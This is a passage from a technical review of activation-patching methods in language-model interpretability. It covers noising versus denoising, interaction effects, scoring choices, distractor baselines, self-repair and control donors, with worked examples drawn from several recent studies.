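In transformers, an attention head that depends on an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and redundant heads that can replace each other behave like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda's longer example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" in response to the combination. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words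 (the vectors that represent them at the input) are necessary. Denoising a single component shows that only the neuron is sufficient, because restoring the head's output leaves "Peace" corrupted.

The neuron's success in this test also shows that sufficiency can mean little for a late site. The neuron's clean activation already reflects the clean results of all the earlier steps, so restoring it restores those results too. To find out which word each component depends on, an experimenter could corrupt only "Nobel" or only "Peace".

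*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the disagreement between directions to classify connections. It adds a third type of gate, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute separately to a sum, as in the half-signal case. The paper proves that noising finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but can miss inputs of OR gates, while denoising finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but can miss inputs of AND gates. A connection that only noising finds therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

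The classification depends on using equally strict thresholds in both searches. If noising keeps more connections than denoising, some ADDER inputs will look like AND inputs. With matched thresholds, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined different functions that the task required. Most automatic circuit-finding methods use noising, so they tend to miss some of the backup paths.

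### Interaction effects

The gates are extreme examples of a general problem, which is that an activation's effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analysed this dependence with causal mediation analysis, the statistical method from which patching developed. Denoising measures the activation's effect while the rest of the model processes the corrupted input. Noising measures it while the rest processes the clean input. The difference between these effects is the interaction. With A as the clean run, it is

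$$\mathrm{INT} = L_{AA} - L_{BA} - L_{AB} + L_{BB}.$$

Dividing the interaction by $L_{AA} - L_{BB}$ gives $r_2 - r_1$, the difference between the two recoveries. Their sum gives the crossed score, so the same four runs provide both measures.

Transformers make interactions hard to avoid. When an experimenter patches one component, the residual stream still carries information from the recipient's input around it, and later layers combine the two in nonlinear ways. For an output that varies smoothly with the residual stream, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

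$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction disappears if the component or its bypass is the same in both runs, or if the later computation simply adds their effects.

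The interaction was measured in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". The corrupted prompts replaced the names so that none appeared twice. L9H9, an attention head that copies the correct name to the output, had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575 logits. Its noising effect was only 0.294 logits, the twelfth largest. The interaction, which is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, was −2.281 logits, so the head mattered much less when the rest of the model had the clean input.

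Heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Their denoising effects were close to zero, and nearly all of their noising effect was interaction. All nine of these heads ranked in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one did by denoising effect. The cutoff was 26 because earlier researchers had identified that many heads in the circuit. An experimenter who patched in only one direction would have missed important heads, and different ones depending on the direction.

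How much the directions disagree also depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the heads' noising and denoising effects was 0.996 for a grammar task in which one word changed between singular and plural. For the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names. In GPT-2 medium, replacing all the names gave a correlation of only 0.15. Similar prompts therefore make it safer to rely on one direction, but they can hide parts of the mechanism. Swapping the two names still leaves one name appearing twice. With this swap, the top 26 heads found by noising no longer included any of the four induction heads, which belong to the group that tracks the repetition.

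Testing a method on artificial models may not reveal the problem. Transformers compiled from short programs are a common benchmark for interpretability methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of them, and in 99 the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair.

Reversing a patch can show that an interaction exists, but not which components are involved. Identifying them requires patching combinations of heads. Four backup heads in GPT-2 small had negative interactions, which suggests that they overlap in function with the main name-copying heads. If so, their noising effects should grow when the main heads are patched too. For three of the four, the effect changed by at most 0.02. Another backup head, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the experimenters also patched the main heads.

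The same uncertainty applies to groups of heads. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit with their corrupted activations lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was corrupted, so a single number for their importance would be misleading in either state.

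A nonzero interaction also doesn't prove that components work together, because the formula uses only the four outputs, regardless of what produced them. In the equal-damage example, the interaction is $4 - 2 - 2 - 4 = -4$, even though the patch transferred no information. A zero interaction doesn't rule out damage either. If the damaged model had no preference between "Paris" and "Rome", the interaction would be $4 - 0 - 0 - 4 = 0$.

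### Why a patch can succeed where an ablation fails

Noising and ablation both test necessity, but they can disagree. In the earlier example, patching any one of the three carriers flipped the answer to "Paris", but ablating any one of them left it at "Rome", so each carrier is sufficient under patching but not necessary under ablation. The theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* explains this difference.

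Crossing the overwrites makes this result less surprising. In that example, the preference for "Rome" over "Paris" was +3 in the recipient run and −9 in the donor run. Patching one donor carrier into the recipient moves the preference from +3 to −1, which flips the answer to "Paris". Patching one recipient carrier into the donor moves it from −9 to −5, so the answer stays "Paris". Each patch recovers 4/12, or one third, of the difference between the runs. With $n$ identical carriers that together hold the whole difference, each patch would recover $1/n$. The forward patch flips the answer because the recipient starts close to the threshold, so counting flips in one direction would hide the fact that each carrier holds only a third of the signal.

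The paper reports a similar dissociation in a small trained transformer. The model looks up a value for a key, but one prompt format disguises the key, so the model has to decode it first. Patching the output of the first MLP gave a median recovery of 1.043 and flipped the answer in 85 per cent of cases. With the weights feeding that site ablated, the model still answered 57 per cent of the recipient-format inputs correctly. Nearly all its other answers came from looking up the disguised key as written, so the ablation removed the decoding step but spared the lookup.

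The theorem assumes that removing one carrier leaves the others unchanged. This is often false in a transformer, since ablating an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Across 39 ablations in small trained models, the theory's predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff appeared to separate accurate from inaccurate cases in the first 14 ablations, but not in the full set.

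Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, compared patching in both directions with ablation in a setting where the additive assumption holds exactly. They ran human and AI-written texts through BERT and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart using 9,216 numbers, which they call neurons, 768 from each of the 12 layers. They then used a selection procedure to pick the 53 to 92 neurons most useful for detecting text from a given AI model. They replaced the values of these neurons for one text with those from another text on the same kind of subject, and compared the results with those for random sets of the same number of neurons.

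| Intervention | Range over six AI models | Comparison with random sets |
|---|---|---|
| AI values into human text: classified as AI | 1.07–8.15% | 10–16 times as many |
| Human values into AI text: classified as human | 0.65–5.74% | 7–12 times as many |
| Average values: loss of accuracy | 0.03–1.06 points | 0.00–0.06 points |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.11 points for five of the six AI models. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected neurons are sufficient to drive the classifier's AI predictions and partly necessary to preserve them, and that many other neurons carry the same signal. The comparison with random sets supports the claim that the selected neurons matter more than others. But "sufficient" is too strong, because the patch left at least 91 per cent of the classifications unchanged. The low rate of change is unsurprising, since the classifier still receives thousands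 of unpatched values.

The ablation was also a weaker intervention than the patch. The training data contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, so the average values lie midway between the two classes. Replacing a text's values with these averages moves the classifier's score, on average, only half as far as replacing them with values from the other class. The ablation would therefore have a smaller effect than the patch even without redundancy.

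Blicharz and Grunwald attribute the lower rate in the reverse direction to the AI signal in the unpatched neurons. But the classifier is linear, so exchanging the selected values between two texts moves their scores by equal and opposite amounts. Any difference in flip rates must come from how far the texts start from the decision boundary. The experimenters edited the classifier's input after BERT had finished running, so the results concern what the classifier uses and don't show that BERT itself uses these neurons.

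### Two-way swaps with ambiguous words

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, patched in both directions in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each pair of prompts used a word in two senses, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". At each layer, they swapped the residual stream between the two runs and compared the patched model's ten most likely next tokens with the donor run's. The table shows the average share of matching tokens for words with unrelated meanings, with both directions in each cell.

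| Layers | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.28 / 0.34 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| Middle | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
| Late | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.95 |

The late-layer figures rule out equal damage. Scott and colleagues used only pairs whose unpatched top tokens overlapped by less than 0.4. If both crossed runs had produced the same ten tokens, the two shares would have added up to less than 1.4. In GPT-2 small, they added up to 1.93 in late layers and 1.56 in middle layers, so the output followed the donor in both directions. In Qwen's middle layers the sum was 1.35, so this test alone can't rule out equal damage there. The early-layer shares are no higher than the overlap the selection rule allowed between unpatched runs.

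Scott and colleagues take the symmetry between the directions as evidence that late layers encode the word's meaning in context, even though the two vectors look more alike there than in middle layers. This interpretation is less certain because of where the patch was applied. In the "bank" example, the prompts differ only in their last word, so the activation at "bank" is identical in both runs, and swapping it could not have changed anything. For such pairs, the swap must have taken place at the end of the prompt. A late-layer activation there holds almost everything the model uses to predict the next token, so swapping it would make the output follow the donor regardless of how the prompts differed. The middle-layer results are more informative because the model still has to do more of the computation after the patch.

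### Comparing two donors in the same recipient

Crossed overwrites change the donor and the recipient at the same time. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) show in *RouteVerify* how this can make a loss of information look like a transfer. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers each contain several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each token. They asked whether a model uses information about correctness in the router's scores to judge a step in a written solution.

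They assembled 290 pairs of solutions, each pair for the same problem. In one solution the step under evaluation was correct, and in the other it contained the first error. The model had to judge the step, and the experimenters measured its margin $M$, the average log-probability per token of the verdict "incorrect" minus that of "correct". They then patched activations between the solutions in both directions and averaged the movement towards the verdict that matched the donor. Writing E for the solution with the error, C for the correct one, and $E \leftarrow C$ for recipient E with an activation from C, the paired effect is

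$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(M_E - M_C) - (M_{E \leftarrow C} - M_{C \leftarrow E})\big].$$

The paired effect is positive whenever the patches shrink the gap between the two margins. Suppose the margins start at +2 and −2, and an uninformative overwrite weakens both judgments to +0.5 and −0.5. The paired effect is 1.5, which looks like a large shift towards the donors. The crossed score is positive only when the gap reverses, so it avoids this false positive and is −0.25 here. But a site that carried three-eighths of the signal would produce the same two scores, so neither score can show whether the patches transferred information or only weakened the judgments.

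Du and colleagues therefore kept the recipient fixed and took two donors from a different problem, one with a correct step ($C'$) and one with an error ($E'$). For a recipient $r$, the donor contrast is

$$D_r = M_{r \leftarrow E'} - M_{r \leftarrow C'}.$$

Both runs now contain an activation from another run, patched into the same context. Subtracting one run's margin from the other's cancels the recipient's starting margin and any disruption common to both patches, leaving the effect of the difference between the donors.

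The same comparison can distinguish the cases that the four landmark runs could not. The recipient is the Colosseum prompt. One donor activation comes from a prompt about the Louvre, which is in Paris, and the other from a prompt about the Trevi Fountain, which is in Rome. If the site carries half the signal, patching in the Louvre activation should give a logit difference of 0, and patching in the Trevi activation should leave it near −4. If overwriting the site with any activation destroys the preference between the cities, both patches should give 0.

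In eight of the nine models that Du and colleagues tested, simple classifiers could detect from the router's scores whether a step was correct. Replacing those scores in every layer that had a router produced a positive paired effect in all nine models, larger than the effect of a random change of the same size. But the donor contrast, which keeps the recipient fixed and varies whether the donor step is correct, showed a clear difference in only one model, and in none when the experimenters replaced the scores in a single layer. The router's scores thus contained information about correctness and affected the judgment, but in most models the judgment didn't follow that information.

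In eight of the nine models, patching the residual stream at one layer and the last token of the step made the model more likely to favour "incorrect" when the activation came from an erroneous step than when it came from a correct one. This is evidence against the possibility that the null result occurred because the test is too weak to detect anything.

The residual-stream results also show why a positive crossed score doesn't identify which property the patch transferred. Dividing the average paired effect by the average original gap gives the mean of the two recoveries, which is used to calculate the crossed score. When the experimenters replaced the residual stream across a whole step, the crossed score ranged from −0.52 in GPT-OSS-120B to 0.80 in GPT-OSS-20B, two open models from OpenAI. It was also positive in Qwen3.6, the one model without a clear donor contrast in the residual stream.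 These two results are compatible because the contrast used only the last token and donors from other problems. A whole step from a solution to the same problem can transfer the step's numbers and wording as well as its correctness.

Keeping the recipient the same doesn't remove every such difference, since correct and erroneous steps may also differ in style or vocabulary. Du and colleagues tested this by comparing donors that had the same correctness label but different wording. In six of the eight models they could test, the contrast between correct and erroneous donors was larger than wording alone produced. In OLMoE, one of the other two, a substantial part of the contrast came from surface content.

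## Scoring whether the output follows the donor or merely degrades

In the experiments described so far, He and Wu counted exact answers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used logit differences, and Scott and colleagues compared lists of likely tokens. The choice of score matters because damage can move a score in the same direction as a successful transfer. Experimenters also need a baseline, the score they should expect from a patch that only does damage.

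### How damage affects each score

Zhang and Nanda compared three scores: the probability of the donor's answer, the normalised logit difference (the normalised recovery used for crossed overwrites) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the patched distribution $P$ is from the donor run's distribution $P_D$ over all tokens $t$:

$$D_{KL}(P_D \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_D(t)\,\ln\frac{P_D(t)}{P(t)}$$

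The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The next table shows these scores for the invented probabilities for the landmark prompts. For the KL divergence, all tokens other than the two cities count as a single outcome.

| Score | No patch | Value transferred | Computation damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
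| Normalised logit difference | 0 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| KL divergence from the donor run | 2.81 | 0.15 | 1.83 |

The damaged run recovers 31 per cent of the logit difference, mostly because "Rome" lost probability, although "Paris" is still very unlikely. The KL divergence also improves by about a third, mainly because "Paris" gained a little of the probability that "Rome" lost. Measuring the divergence from the recipient run would be worse, because it shows only that the output changed. That divergence is 1.04 for the transfer and 0.83 for the damage.

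The probability of "Paris" separates the two cases best here, but if it starts at 0.02, a patch that works against "Paris" can lower it by at most 0.02. Zhang and Nanda ran into this problem in the indirect object task, where two attention heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping names, probability detected one of these heads, while the logit difference and the KL divergence detected both. They recommend the logit difference partly for this reason. It works well for finding components, but an experimenter who wants to show a transfer should also report the combined probability of the two answers.

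*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence but cannot exceed 0.693. This bound keeps a single token with almost no probability from dominating the score. The divergence still measures only the distance from a reference run, and the study separately reports how much of the answer's margin is recovered.

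Counting exact answers avoids some false positives. In the damaged run, "Rome" is still the top answer unless some other token has more than 0.20. But a count misses any effect too small to change the top answer. Ranks are harder to interpret, because "Paris" could rise to second place through damage alone if thousands of tokens share the remaining 0.75.

Answers with several tokens need a score for the whole answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each of two candidate numbers, with each token conditional on those before it, and compares the totals. The comparison can also include more than two candidates. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses ten levels of confidence and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the model's original choice. This score is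 zero if a patch makes all ten equally likely. Using the logit of the donor's answer in place of the original choice would measure movement towards the donor, and a model with no preference among the ten would still score zero.

### Using the other wrong answers as the baseline

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Parsa Mazaheri applied this idea to counts of answers. The experiments tested whether activations in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers, carry the language of a passage. Each prompt contains a table that assigns a symbol to each of four languages, a three-sentence passage, and a question asking for the symbol of the passage's language. In one prompt, the table assigns W to Finnish, K to Japanese, V to Swedish and Z to Turkish, and the passage is in Japanese, so the recipient answer is K.

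Suppose the donor's passage is in Swedish. The donor has a table of its own, so a patch that transfers only the language should make the model answer V, the hybrid answer. Nothing in the hypothesis predicts W or Z, which serve as distractors. The estimator is the rate of the predicted answer minus the mean rate of the distractors:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \Pr(a = s_d) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\Pr(a = s)$$

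Here $a$ is the model's answer, $s_d$ is the predicted answer and $D$ is the set of distractors. The recipient's correct answer is in neither term. The table shows what happens if the patch destroys the computation and the model guesses.

| Candidate | Role | Rate without the patch | Rate if the patched model guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | recipient answer | 1 | 0.25 |
| V | predicted answer | 0 | 0.25 |
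| W | distractor | 0 | 0.25 |
| Z | distractor | 0 | 0.25 |

The estimator gives 0.25 − (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0, which is correct for a patch that transferred nothing. Subtracting the unpatched run's rate of answering V from the patched run's rate gives 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, because the unpatched model almost never answers V. If the patch breaks only a share $g$ of the cases, the estimator still gives 0, while this difference is $g/4$.

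More data would not correct this error. With 150 cases, a guessing model would score between about 0.18 and 0.32, so the confidence interval would exclude zero and the result would look reliable. One of Mazaheri's runs used the unpatched baseline and produced six confident false positives.

The model could choose only among the four candidates. Without this restriction, its most likely token was often a blank line, and its measured accuracy on the same trials fell from 95.5 to 14.4 per cent. But the restriction also forces a broken model to choose a candidate, so its guesses look like real answers. Checking the total probability of the candidates, as *Test, then Route* does, would show how often this happens.

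The estimator's expected value is exactly zero only if a damaged model outputs every symbol equally often. In practice, the rates of individual symbols after damaging patches ranged from 0.061 to 0.460. Because the tables were random, each symbol was sometimes the predicted answer and sometimes a distractor, so most of the bias cancelled out. The remaining bias was +0.004 for one random assignment of donors to recipients and −0.015 for another.

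How donors are assigned can also affect which effects look significant. In a second task, tracking objects as they change places, 15 to 23 of 42 components passed the significance test under each of four assignments, but only 14 passed under all four. Nearly all the results that changed with the assignment came from single attention heads with small effects.

### Results at different depths

Mazaheri patched the residual stream at the end of the prompt in 150 pairs and repeated the layer sweep with three donor assignments. The four candidates' rates sum to 1, so each distractor's average rate is $(1 - \text{accuracy} - \hat{\Delta})/3$, where accuracy is the rate of the recipient answer. The last column of the table comes from this calculation.

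| Patched layers | Estimator $\hat{\Delta}$ | Accuracy | Each distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.91–0.93 | about 0.03 |
| 36 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.03–0.04 |
| 39 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.02–0.05 |
| 42 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.03–0.05 |
| 45 | 0.23 to 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.07–0.11 |
| 48–57 | 0.14 to 0.32 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.16–0.23 |

Patches up to layer 33 had no effect. At layers 39 and 42, when the model stopped giving the recipient's answer, it usually gave the predicted answer instead, and distractors stayed rare, which is good evidence of transfer. By layer 48, accuracy had fallen from 0.92 to 0.19 and the distractors were approaching the guessing rate of 0.25. Mazaheri concludes that patches this late replace all of the model's remaining computation, and interprets only the results from layers 36 to 42. The effect at layer 36 is the least certain of these, since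 it would disappear if every pair were as biased as the worst one observed.

However, low accuracy alone is a poor sign of damage, because a perfect transfer would also eliminate the recipient answer. The patch nearly eliminated it in He and Wu's main models. The distractor rate is more useful, since a clean transfer should leave it low.

This changes the reading of Mazaheri's results for Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google. Moving the patch from layer 37 to layer 40 raised the estimate from 0.11–0.17 to 0.55–0.65 and lowered accuracy from about 0.75 to 0.09–0.15. A transfer of the language explains the layer 40 result better than wholesale copying does, though Mazaheri calls it the study's strongest sign of copying. Each distractor's rate works out to only about 0.1, so roughly two thirds of the answers were the predicted one. A copied answer would be the symbol from the donor's own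 table, which usually differs from the predicted symbol.

A check on Qwen supports this distinction. In 8 of 60 pairs, the donor's answer matched the predicted one. Excluding those pairs lowered the rate of predicted answers at layer 57 from 0.367 to 0.288, close to guessing, but left it at 0.48 at layer 48. Copying therefore seems to explain much of the effect at layer 57 but little of it at layer 48. Choosing the donor's table so that its answer was always a separate candidate would have made it possible to count copied answers directly.

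The test also works only if the model does the task well before the patch. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 61 per cent of the questions correctly. Every layer with a significant effect had a patched accuracy of 0.34 or less, and the distractor rates were high throughout, so the experiment could not locate a transfer.

Scoring only exact answers can also miss a weak transfer. When Mazaheri patched only the final token, the estimator was 0.025, within the noise. But a graded score, the predicted symbol's logit margin over the distractors, rose by 0.55 (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.83). The patch had shifted the logits toward the predicted symbol without changing the model's choice.

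### A rank measure that hid the effect

Mazaheri also measured whether the donor's language was readable inside the model a few layers after the patch. A lens, a linear map that converts an intermediate activation into approximate scores for the vocabulary, gave each language name a rank. The main measure was the percentile rank

$$R = 1 - \frac{n}{|V| - 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens with a higher score and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, here 248,320.

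With a vocabulary this large, $R$ barely distinguishes between high ranks. A rise from rank 20,000 to rank 10,000 adds 0.04 to $R$, while a rise from rank 100 to rank 1 adds 0.0004. In one example, the correct language ranked 1,155th and scored 0.9953, although none of the top tokens was related to languages.

The measure $L = -\log_{10}(1 + n)$ reverses this weighting, with the first rise adding 0.3 and the second adding 2. On this scale, the effect of patching the residual stream at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at any component below layer 36. On the percentile scale, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7, and no confidence interval excluded a ratio of 1. The largest effect on the percentile scale was also at layer 48 instead of layer 39. An experimenter who used only the percentile scale would have missed the concentration around layer 39.

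A claim about the output needs a score taken from the output, because even a good readout measure doesn't show that the model uses the information. Patches to the residual stream, the attention output and a single attention head at layer 39 moved the logarithmic rank by nearly the same amount, between 1.63 and 1.83, but their effects on the predicted answer's margin were 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35. The residual-stream patch produced the predicted answer in 29 of 80 pairs, and the attention-output patch did so in one.

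### When later layers restore the recipient's value

A patch can transfer a value that later layers then replace. A language patched in at layer 33 did not survive, and Mazaheri's preferred explanation is that later layers read the recipient's passage again and recomputed its language.

The evidence for this is incomplete. Measurements three to five layers after the patch show whether the value arrived, and measurements in a fixed late band show whether it lasted. At layer 33, the donor's language was not detectable even in the earlier measurements, so there may have been little for later layers to replace. Mazaheri also lists other ways a value could fade, including a poor fit with the surrounding activations.

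One attempt to test the explanation also patched the last twelve tokens of the passage, to remove the source of the recipient's language. This made no difference, but the model could still get the language from the rest of the passage. A proper test would block access to the whole passage after the patch.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives more general evidence that models rebuild information from other positions. The study corrupts some input tokens, then patches one position at a time. At the first layer of a small ten-layer model, patches at corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of patches at clean positions. At later layers, the clean positions mattered more, and pretrained models showed the same shift on three tasks. A late-layer patch at the position that was originally changed can therefore have no effect even though the model still uses the information at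 other positions.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found clearer signs of restoration in Ouro-1.4B, a looped transformer that runs the same layers up to four times. The model solved word problems of the form $a + b - c$, such as one about a girl who has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. In the activation from which the model predicts the last digit of the answer, Merin replaced the part that encoded this digit with the corresponding part from another problem.

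| When Merin replaced the digit | Output changed to the donor's digit |
|---|---|
| After loop 1 | 0.9% |
| After loop 2 | 33% |
| After loop 3 | 90% |
| After each of loops 1, 2 and 3 | 91% |

After the patch at the end of loop 2, the later loops restored the original digit in about two thirds of cases. A patch at the end of loop 1 had almost no effect. Repeating the overwrite after each loop prevented the restoration, which confirms that the early patches failed because later loops undid them. The equivalent in an ordinary transformer is to patch the same position at several successive layers.

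Merin mainly asked whether the model also used the intermediate sum $a + b$. Replacing the part that encoded this sum changed the output to the donor's digit in 0.7 per cent of cases after loop 2 and 1.7 per cent after loop 3. The loop 2 result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the sum, since even the answer digit, when overwritten at that point, often didn't carry through to the output. The repeated overwrite produced the donor's digit in about 4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random part of the activation. Merin leaves open whether the model uses the sum.

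### Self-repair

Other components can also offset a patch without restoring the patched value. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small are a well-known example. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such components were already counteracting the main ones before any intervention.

They studied four open language models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. The experimenters varied these neurons' signal with a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their normal values, at $\lambda = -1$ they have their values from the opposite version of the statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ they are halfway between. An ordinary patch therefore corresponds to $\lambda = -1$. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a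 later component $r$ contributed to the original verdict, and fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The first term is the component's contribution apart from the main neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is its response to them. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight that opposes the verdict more as the main signal gets stronger. Removing the main signal removes this opposition, which looks like a backup switching on.

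Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The experimenters fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at doses in between, where the typical error was 9 per cent of a component's range. This fits a gradual response better than a sudden switch, although other smooth curves could fit as well.

Under patching, the equation means that compensation depends on the size of the change. Moving from $\lambda = 1$ to 0 raises a counterweight's contribution to the original verdict by $|\gamma_r|$, while a full patch to $\lambda = -1$ raises it by $2|\gamma_r|$. A site with a strong signal can therefore produce only a modest shift towards the donor if its counterweight is also strong. Ablating with zeros or averages makes a change of a different size for each prompt, so the amount of compensation also varies.

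Ahmad and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation. Transformers rescale the residual stream before components read it, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger. This rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the linear rule, and all seven were counterweights. But the main experiments covered only true-or-false verdicts at a single token, and only components selected for their association with words for truth and falsity, so it is unclear how common counterweights are elsewhere.

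*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports that correction occurs in undisturbed models, several times on nearly every token. Compensation after a patch therefore does not prove that the patch put the model into an abnormal state.

### Positive controls for null results

A patch may have no effect because the site is unused, or because of restoration, compensation or an insensitive test. A positive control is an intervention that should change the output if the test works. Merin argues that a null result from patching part of an activation means little without a control at the same distance from the output and with a signal of similar strength. If the control fails, Merin treats the test as impossible to score. For example, patching Ouro's answer digit after loop 1 changed 0.9 per cent of outputs, so a null result for the intermediate sum at that point would not be evidence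 about the sum.

A test with Qwen2.5-7B gave a more informative null result. The model completed "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires it to identify the country without naming it. At the city's last token, replacing the part of the activation that encoded the country changed the answer to the donor country's capital in 79 per cent of 1,038 pairs. Replacing the whole activation did so in 85 per cent. At the prompt's last token, a simple classifier could identify the country with at least 92 per cent accuracy from layer 12 on, but neither patch changed any answer at the layers tested. The results at the city's token show that the method can detect a country the model uses. Because replacing the whole activation also had no effect at the prompt's last token, the null result there can't be explained by patching the wrong part. However, the country's signal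 was strong, so this control is only weak evidence that the method would detect a faint one.

The control can also show that a null result is uninformative. In Ouro, Merin looked for a running total at the end of the sentence that gives $b$. Replacing the part of the activation that should encode the total had no effect, but neither did replacing the whole activation at every token in the sentence's tail. Replacing the activation at the token for $b$ itself changed the answer in 91 per cent of pairs. The model evidently used $b$ from its own token, so the test could not show whether it had also formed a total.

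Ablation results need controls as well. Mazaheri found that replacing several components with their averages left accuracy unchanged on a comparison question that did not require the passage's language. Setting one MLP's output to zero lowered accuracy on the same question by 22 percentage points, so the question was not too easy to show any harm.

An experimenter can rule out restoration by later layers by overwriting every position through which the value might travel, at every layer. Merin did this with arithmetic problems such as $a = k + b$, $b = d_1 + d_2$, where the digits $k$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are given and the model must find $a$. The patch covered all five tokens between the equation for $b$ and the token just before the answer. The donor and recipient had the same final answer but differed in $k$ and in either $d_1$ or $d_2$, and so in $b$. A transferred $b$ would therefore produce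 an answer that was wrong for both prompts.

Patching the five tokens produced the predicted answer in at most 0.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs of each type. The same patch at $d_1$ or $d_2$, whichever differed between the two problems, produced it in 88 to 90 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence that the five tokens don't carry $b$ on its own. The test could not detect whether they carry a finished answer, because both prompts in each pair had the same answer. When Merin repeated the test with pairs whose answers differed, the donor's answer appeared in about 8 per cent of cases, and most of that effect came from the equals sign.

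## Control donors, and checks that nothing else was transferred

Even if the Eiffel Tower activation makes the model answer "Paris" in the Colosseum prompt far more often than any other wrong answer, an activation from any landmark prompt might have had the same effect. So might random numbers of the same size. To find out, the experimenter repeats the patch with control donors, which are replacement vectors that lack the property under test. The original donor, which the hypothesis is about, is called the matched donor.

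### What each control donor rules out

In the first six rows of the table, the recipient is the Colosseum prompt and the matched donor is the Eiffel Tower prompt. The last two rows apply to tasks such as arithmetic, where the matched donor is a run on the recipient's own problem.

| Control donor | Expected result if the matched donor's content matters | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|---|
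| The recipient's own activation | No change at all | The patching code has a fault |
| A different input with the same value (another Colosseum prompt) | Still "Rome" | Mixing two runs is enough to change the answer |
| A different input with another value (a Big Ben prompt) | "London" | Any other landmark leads to "Paris" |
| Random noise of equal size | "Paris" stays rare | A disturbance of this size leads to "Paris" |
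| Zeros | "Paris" stays rare | Removing the recipient's information leads to "Paris" |
| The matched donor's activation from another layer | "Paris" becomes rarer | The layer doesn't matter |
| A run on another problem | Correct answers become rarer | A run on any problem would do |
| One fixed donor for all recipients | Correct answers become rarer | The patch supplies something general, such as a cue to start calculating |

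The first control should be to overwrite a run's activations with copies of themselves, which is easy to do and should change nothing. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested whether one run of a model can pass on a fact to another. The recipient read a passage with the answer blanked out, and the donor read the full passage. Without a patch, the recipient answered 20 per cent of the questions correctly. When its activations were overwritten with their own copies, the score was still exactly 20 per cent at every layer tested. *Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard, requiring identical choices and probabilities that matched to within 0.00001.

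### Why the matched donor alone is not enough

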